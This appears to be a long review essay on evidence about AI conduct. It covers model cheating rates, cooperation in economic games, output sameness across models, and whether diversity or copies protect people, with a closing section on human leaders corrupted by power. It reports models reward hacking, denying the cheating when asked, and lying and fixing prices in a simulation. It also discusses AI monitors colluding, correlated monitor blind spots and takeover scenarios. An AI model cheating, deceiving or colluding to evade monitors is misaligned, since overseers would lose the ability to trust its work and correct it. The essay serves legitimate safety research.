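The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All of these models presumably learned from a great deal of human writing, so what they inherited from it can't by itself determine how often a model cheats. Even the three Google models differ almost eightfold. An average over all 20 would describe hardly any of them, and it would change whenever a company released a new model. It makes little sense to give future AI systems a single base rate for good conduct, whether the figure comes from people or from today's models. It is more useful to compare them with systems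 trained in a similar way.

The low figures still show that developers can train capable agents that rarely cheat on these tasks, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning inevitably produces cheats. But they don't establish how much reinforcement learning each model had, or which part of its training kept cheating rare.

Each rate also depends on the situation. An average of 8 percent could come from a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. People in public goods games also adjust to what others do, but few groups change so abruptly.

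How much cheating researchers find also depends on how they look for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 22 models' attempts at a set of cybersecurity problems and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the successful ones. An earlier audit had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Stern warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

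The headline of Cawley's (2026) article on the Gray Swan results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents small cheats as a warning about more serious settings, which seems reasonable. Honesty in small matters is much weaker evidence of honesty in large ones, because a model that behaves well only to please its grader would also behave well on any test it recognized.

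### A test that could settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be how often a model breaks a rule when it believes that doing so is to its advantage and that nobody will notice, and whether this becomes more common as reinforcement learning continues. Researchers could start several training runs from one well-behaved model. Some runs would reward only results, and others would also devote a twentieth of the training to good conduct, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did. Within each group, they would vary how often an unnoticed violation earned extra points. At regular stages, they would use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to make one copy of the model believe someone checks its work and another believe nobody does.

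As Baum and colleagues would point out, no test of behavior can prove that a model complies when unobserved, because it may have recognized the test. But evidence can still make one explanation much more likely than another. Researchers could also check the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being graded, as Anthropic has already done with some of its models.

If the two copies kept behaving alike through much longer training, inherited good conduct would look durable, at least under that training method. If they diverged in behavior only in the runs that rewarded unnoticed violations, developers would know to find and remove such rewards. Byrnes's prediction would gain the most support if the copies diverged in every run, including those with good reviewers and regular training in good conduct.

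## How cooperative AI systems are in experiments

Researchers have given language models many of the games that economists use with people, so we can compare the two directly. The most common is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used a version in which cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. One player's points are:

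| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating. People who play such a game only once cooperate about 37 percent of the time, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

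### From generous models to free riders

In early tests, language models looked at least as cooperative as people, though even these early models differed a lot. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports that models such as GPT-4 could cooperate but often became unforgiving after a partner defected. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play repeatedly against opponents that defected at random. Llama2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

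Reasoning models, which came later, work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with versions that reason. Each played 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 100 one-shot public goods games. In the public goods games, four players each gave everything or nothing and shared double the total.

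| Model, and its reasoning version | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its Thinking version | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but hardly at all in Claude, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish. DeepSeek-V3 was already selfish without reasoning.

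Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it used 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

Groups earned less when their members played selfishly. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

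Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. Each copy also had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the original experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were five tokens or fewer.

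Even the models that matched people's contributions did so with a different mix of rewards and punishments. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

By 2026, selfish play was no longer limited to reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on one-shot versions of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed nothing in about 80 percent of its public goods games.

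Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In one version, players could agree on a *contract*. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so a selfish player should cooperate.

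In another version, players could hand their decision to a *mediator* with a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does, so nobody who delegates can be exploited.

| Change to the games | Share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Contracts | 80% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
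| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 32% |
| The same, with records of their past partners' play too | 23% |

In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 80 percent. Direct reciprocity, in which players return each other's cooperation, is worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma when that chance is above 50 percent, so even a selfish player had good reason to cooperate.

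Records of past play could in theory also sustain cooperation, but the models used them badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated with someone else than with partners who had no record. GPT-4o also did poorly with mediators, partly because it didn't delegate to them consistently.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. The surviving models achieved at least 99 percent of the possible gain with contracts, mediators or repetition, compared with about 2 percent without any of these. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so these results are good evidence that institutions can make selfish agents cooperate, but very little evidence that the agents care about each other.

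### Longer memories

Repeating a game often does less to sustain cooperation when models see more of the past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through four games for up to 500 rounds and told them to aim for a high total payoff over the long run. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 21 percent when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher.

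The content of the models' memory mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation came back. A single defection can lead to retaliation, which stays in the record and leads to more retaliation. Very long memories may also make people less cooperative, as they did in an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite.

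Liu and colleagues also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long-term future in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games. They suggest that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98 percent of the examples they selected ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may partly have just learned to cooperate.

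### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic's four largest models all had rates between 69 and 71.5 percent. Google's rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

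The decline at OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because the comparison uses the smallest models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the other 16 also played each other. The choice of opponent affects the rates a lot. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that cooperation also increases when similar models play each other. The human figure of 37 percent comes from one-shot games, while most of the models' games lasted ten rounds.

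The final round may be more revealing, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. That could mean Claude places some value on cooperating for its own sake, though Affonso allows that the model may simply not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds.

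### How much the instructions matter

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, cooperated around 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games and almost never in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. Affonso's games were mostly repeated, which explains some of the difference. But Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximize its own points.

A model that defects under that instruction gives the right answer to the problem, and a kind person taking an economics exam would give the same one. But this doesn't explain all the selfish play. Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, and o1-mini still free-rode.

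Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured the effect of a stated goal. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 units when the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and 4 when it is 90 percent. A group that wants the most money on average should therefore pay only if the risk is above 50 percent.

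Human groups reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Most still paid when the risk was zero.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk, with no goal stated | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
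| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Kindness can't explain the payments at zero risk, because the units in the pool are lost and help nobody. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may default to an equal split when someone describes a shared target. In separate questions, three of the models could mostly work out whether paying or keeping would earn more at a given risk, but the answer hardly affected what they paid.

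If a model can play generously by default, and one sentence about goals can nearly eliminate that generosity, we should be careful about treating either generous or ungenerous play as the model's character.

### Replaying published experiments

Language models' training data presumably includes many accounts of these games, so the models may be repeating what those accounts describe. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes on a public goods game. People's contributions usually fall over repeated rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, as published theory predicts, but they didn't start defecting when Teo told them a round was the last. Teo concludes that they recognize a type of game and retrieve a way of playing it, without working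 out what to do as they play.

One way to check for memorized play is to change a game's payoffs so that the famous result is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 fairly small open models this way. In the ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer normally gets nothing, and people tend to refuse less than about a third of the money. Bin Tareaf gave players 40 points out of 100 for refusing, so the models should have refused any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, much as people do in the ordinary game. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason refused at the right level.

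Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Last-round defection is common in published experiments, but here it lowered the model's score.

The ordinary versions showed little human-like play after the opening. In a public goods game, eight of 11 models started with contributions close to the human average, but none were close by round ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, average human cooperation rates range from 20 to 50 percent across studies, and all 12 models fell outside that range. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a similar gap when partners changed every round. People cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time.

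Trivial changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf listed the two options in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. These small models may be more erratic than the leading ones, but they hardly have a disposition to cooperate if their choices depend this much on which option comes first.

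### Whether games measure character

Cooperation games measure a lasting trait in people. Li and Shirado cite research showing that people who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others, and that their choices correlate with how they treat people outside the laboratory. We can't assume the same holds for AI systems.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of consistency in groups of ten players by adding bots that always gave everything they had. The bots stopped the usual decline in contributions among GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model then played a single round with nine strangers, and having played with the bots made no significant difference to how much it gave. GPT-4.1 also gave more, relative to what it expected from others, when everyone could see its contributions and its group included two of the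 bots. Being watched affects how people behave too, as in the dictator game.

A stronger test would disguise the game or give it realistic consequences. Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a story for two models, and Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated while o1-mini still mostly defected. So their results don't depend on the standard wording, though a story with the same payoffs is fairly easy to recognize as a game. Affonso planned to test cover stories but didn't run them at scale, and notes that nobody has shown these dispositions carry over to ordinary conversation with real money at stake.

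Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, lied and fixed prices in the simulated business, which is a more realistic setting. Price-fixing is a form of cooperation in which sellers refrain from undercutting each other and customers pay more as a result. Tewolde and colleagues also warn about such collusion. A high score in a two-player game shows how a model treats the other player, but not whether it cares about anyone outside the game.

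There is little evidence that human cooperation rates carry over to AI systems. A few models in Affonso's comparison happen to come close to 37 percent, but others almost never cooperate or do so most of the time, and one model's rate can change completely with the instructions. The rates measured for AI models may also be out of date, because the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna, is older than the GPT-6.2 models that Gray Swan tested for cheating.

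The argument from inheritance can hold even if AI systems and people cooperate at different rates, because training may select a character who is kinder or more selfish than the average person. GPT-4o's near-constant cooperation in the one-shot games of Li and Shirado fits a kinder character, and o1's free riding fits a more selfish one. But the argument does depend on there being a fairly stable character to select. Payments that help nobody, and choices that change with the order of the options, suggest that these games often measure something other than such a character.

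## Whether AI systems have diverse goals, and whether diversity protects people

Human goals are so varied that no single goal dominates the world, because people who want other things resist anyone who tries to impose one. If many AI systems also had varied goals, they might check one another in the same way, and people might be fairly safe even if some of the systems were badly made.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal by Hector Zenil and colleagues for an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals, in which none dominates and the others counteract any that turns harmful. They argue that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment in a sufficiently powerful system. To test their proposal, they gave AI systems different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them toward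 extreme positions. Commercial models like GPT-4 and Claude mostly resisted, but this rigidity also made them hard to correct if they were already misaligned. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which Zenil and colleagues consider a source of resilience.

But if good neighbors can influence a system, bad ones can too. The researchers also used prompts to give the systems different goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI systems' goals would differ without such prompts.

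### How alike the answers are

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one thing in each of 96 categories, eight times per category. For trees, 95 percent of the answers were "oak", and for tools 95 percent were "hammer". When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

People's answers vary much more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data from around 2004 on the first example that came to mind for American students. On average, the most popular answer made up 36 percent of the students' responses and 69 percent of the models'. For trees, only 31 percent of the students said "oak". The clearest exception was countries, where 66 percent of the students named their own, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada.

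Even models that avoid the obvious answer tend to agree with each other. When models named an inventor other than Edison, 95 percent of the answers were "Tesla". When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, 44 percent of the answers were "durian".

Longer answers look alike too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family, asked for a motto for a social media page about success, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

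### How far sameness depends on the measure

A similarity of 0.8 does not by itself show that two answers contain the same ideas, because answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity.

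The critics also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5 percent, along with many rarer images, including pickpockets and glaciers. The answers were still very concentrated, but the models can produce unusual metaphors, and different prompts made the answers more varied.

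Tests with right and wrong answers have a similar problem. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of the questions right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 percent of the other half right. Even if their errors on the harder half are unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 76 percent of the questions, and the extra agreement comes from the test rather than from any similarity between the models.

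Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for how hard the questions were and found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But this correction can also hide real similarity. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own results, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, but their similarity appeared when the researchers added other companies' models.

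Similar wording can also hide different ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to coding competitions. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names, but not in their general approach to the problem. Burtch attributes this to what people leave to the AI, since a programmer may choose the method and let the assistant fill in the rest.

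Parikh's one-word answers, such as "oak", avoid most of these difficulties because two answers either match or don't. They are good evidence that models share defaults, but an AI system with almost any goal could answer "oak".

### Where the sameness comes from

Much of the sameness seems to come from the human text that all the companies use, rather than from each company's own training, which would make it harder for rival companies to produce different systems. Parikh tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at several stages of training. Before any post-training, 23 percent of its answers matched the most popular answer among the 105 models. This rose to 54 percent after training on written examples and changed little afterwards. But even before post-training, the model gave the popular answer a higher probability than the other leading candidates in 68 percent of categories, so the examples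 mostly made it produce answers it already ranked highest.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to give a model new preferences. They added a training example that described time as a sandwich, made in the morning and eaten at noon. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model still most often wrote about a river. The river stopped being its most common answer only after they repeated the example five to seven times.

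Developers have some control over how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the same training method produces more or less variety depending on the data. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base also differed in Parikh's census, where one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the other did so in seven.

### Stated values after preference training

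Models also express similar values. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that most put benevolence, security and self-direction first. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models responded to 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the value profiles of every pair of models correlated almost perfectly (0.99 to 1.00). The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of 47 people, but averaging removes the differences between individuals, which the balance argument depends on.

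Training on human preferences can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. The usual method rewards preferred answers while penalizing departures from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under this method has

new odds of A = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. If several companies' raters slightly prefer the same answer, all of their models can end up giving that answer almost every time.

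Training a model to favor one side of a disagreement may also weaken its ability to argue the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly failed to argue for the other side even when instructed to. In most of these failures, they also couldn't tell which of two answers belonged to the other side. Extra practice in telling such answers apart restored much of the lost ability.

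Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided data, and ordinary training may have milder effects. In *Value Drifts* (2025), training on two popular sets of human preferences hardly changed the positions that models had already learned from written examples. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a small loss of variety in the arguments models gave about a value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), models trained to follow instructions expressed more distinct values than models without that training, though this result concerns variety within one model, not differences between models.

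### Whether the goals are alike

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closest to measuring models' goals. Researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes and worked out from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models had more similar values, and the researchers suspect that shared pretraining data is one reason.

These choices are only answers to questions, and they aren't very stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the countries a model favors vary with the setting in which it is deployed. *Knowing But Not Doing* also found that the values models endorse only weakly match the ones they act on, and it found the same for people.

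The models' behavior varies much more than their words do. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests and cooperation rates in Affonso's games differed enormously between models. This doesn't prove that the models have different goals, since two systems could have the same goal of scoring high but have learned different ways to pursue it. But shared words such as "oak" and "serendipity" don't show that all AI systems will behave alike when something is at stake.

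There is much less doubt about copies of one model, because they share all their weights, the numerical strengths of a network's connections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects very capable AI soon, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems. He said that would make "basically 10 minds". Copies can still act differently when they have different instructions or have seen different things. In the Hugging Face incident, many of the OpenAI agents joined in and others did not. But if training has left a flaw in the shared weights, every copy has it.

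### When diversity helps and when it hurts

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 5 percent chance of having a harmful goal. On average 50 will be harmful, whether or not the systems resemble each other. What changes is how far the number can stray from 50. If *p* is the chance for each system, *n* is the number of systems and *ρ* is the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the harmful share is

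√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*] )

With no correlation, the standard deviation of the harmful share is 0.7 percentage points, so the share almost always stays between 3 and 7 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 15 points, so usually hardly any systems are harmful, but occasionally a great many are.

Now suppose that a single harmful system is enough for a catastrophe, perhaps because it can release a virus that the others can't stop. Even if each system's chance of being harmful is only 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent systems is harmful is

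1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In the table, the middle column assumes that the harmful share follows a beta distribution.

| | Independent systems | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that more than half are harmful, at 5% each | practically zero | 3.7% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one is harmful, at 0.1% each | 63% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

So diversity protects people if harmful systems need a majority to do damage, but endangers them if one system is enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports the top row, arguing that systems built on humans are inherently less prone to correlated failures. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) supports the bottom row, warning that any one of several powerful AI systems could destabilize the whole if it had an incentive to seize power. Which row is closer to reality depends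 largely on whether attack is easier than defense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that attackers could have such a large advantage that friendly superintelligent systems might not protect people from a rogue one.

The table holds each system's chance of being harmful fixed, but developers can try to lower it. That is easier with identical systems, because a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them, whereas different systems each have to be investigated separately.

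Differences between AI systems matter most when one has to catch another's mistakes. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10 percent of violations. If a second monitor is equally good and its errors are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent, and if the second monitor is an exact copy, it may add nothing. The monitors need to miss different violations, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether their preferences or even their goals differ. Dhingra (2026) similarly argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety is good depends on the task. People want unexpected ideas from a brainstorming partner, for example, but they want every system to refuse to help with a poisoning.

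### Whether similar systems would side with each other

A monitor also has to be willing to report what it sees. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether similarity makes AI systems cooperate (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, August 2026). They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent.

When nobody mentioned similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models cooperated steadily more as the stated similarity rose, from never at 0 percent to always at 100 percent, with most of the change coming by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, then went back to defecting as similarity approached 100 percent.

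Models can reach this behavior by selfish reasoning. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will make the same choice, and that otherwise the other will defect. Cooperating then earns 80 percent of the 2 points for joint cooperation, or 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 1. By this reasoning, cooperating is better whenever the chance of making the same choice is above 50 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because a player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns an extra point whatever the other does. But many of the models reasoned more or less this way. Their written reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players.

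So the experiment provides little evidence of loyalty to other AI systems. Some of the cooperation may not have depended on real similarity, since Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Each result is based on only ten samples.

The selfish reasoning could still lead to collusion. If two copies of a model monitor each other, each may expect the other to stay silent if it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that collusion may come naturally to copies of one system because they have the same goals. Kundu and colleagues' models also tended to rate each other as highly similar after reading each other's reasoning, so they may not need to be told that they are similar.

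Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity helped cooperation much less in games with more than two players. Suppose your change of plan works only if every other player follows it, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. The plan works 95 percent of the time with one other player, 63 percent with nine, and 0.6 percent with 99. Exact copies in identical circumstances would not have this problem, because each is certain to do what the others do.

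### The case for a balance

Some people expect competing AI systems to keep each other in check. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence that coordinates the intelligence of its members. On this view, AI systems with many different goals could join civilization, and nobody would have to build one perfect ruler.

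The best argument that diverse goals protect people is that conspiracies are hard to run. The members have to find each other, agree on how to share the gains, and keep the plan from anyone who might benefit from exposing it. Eric Drexler points out in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to become harder as the participants grow more numerous and differ more in knowledge and role. An auditor rewarded for catching a misbehaving system has little reason to cover for it. Even copies of the same system might not collude if each cares mainly about its own task.

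AI systems will presumably get better at coordinating gradually. Early conspiracies would then be clumsy, and people could discover them and respond before later ones became dangerous. Fighting is also wasteful and risky, so an AI system might get more of what it wants by trading under the law than by overthrowing it. People's weakness slightly favors peace, because a powerful system would gain little safety by defeating opponents who hardly threaten it.

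Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems that are smart enough to matter to collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another supplement to their book, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths split into warring factions. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths realize they could take the chest.

The comparison assumes that all the systems are sociopaths, which is one of the points in dispute. If some of them cared about people even slightly, the children would have allies. But the comparison exposes a weakness in the argument from trade, because the factions need little trust in each other to agree to divide the treasure.

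The argument about gradual progress is stronger, at least for the next generation or so of systems, because today's models have trouble cooperating in groups and behave very differently depending on who developed them. The argument is much weaker if most of the powerful systems are copies of a few models.

AI systems could keep each other in check and still act toward humans like a government without limits, as the blogger Bayesian Investor points out in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to *Gaming the Future*. Price-fixing is a small-scale example of cooperation at outsiders' expense.

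## Whether good conduct survives a large imbalance of power

If AI systems gained unlimited power over people, human safety would depend on how the systems chose to treat those who couldn't punish them. Nearly all the evidence of human decency comes from people whose neighbors, employers and police could punish them. But researchers have also studied how people behave when they gain power over others.

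### Leaders who could take from their followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, made 162 students at a Swiss business school the leaders of other students in the same room. Each leader anonymously decided how to divide money with one follower or three. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points while the follower lost 180. With three followers, the same total loss was shared among them.

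The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power may not have changed these students' characters. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money, and each follower lost less when there were more of them. A student whose scruples stayed the same could have resisted 50 points and given in to 150. Power usually brings larger rewards outside the laboratory too, so a ruler can behave worse than a clerk of the same character because the ruler has more to gain.

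In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked 270 students what a responsible leader would do. Only 3.3 percent chose the option that took from the follower, and the researchers told everyone this result. Then 168 students each made 15 decisions as leaders. After the fifth decision, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after the tenth they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking from followers, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never did it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 percent of those who gained power.

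The estimated probability of taking in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 percent for leaders who gained power, and stayed near 14 percent for the others. The rise to 25 percent, when leaders only got more followers, could have been due to chance, but the rise to 39 percent, when the larger prize became available, was clear. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

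The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) suggests that power may corrupt such people by making them more narcissistic, but also stresses that not everyone misuses power.

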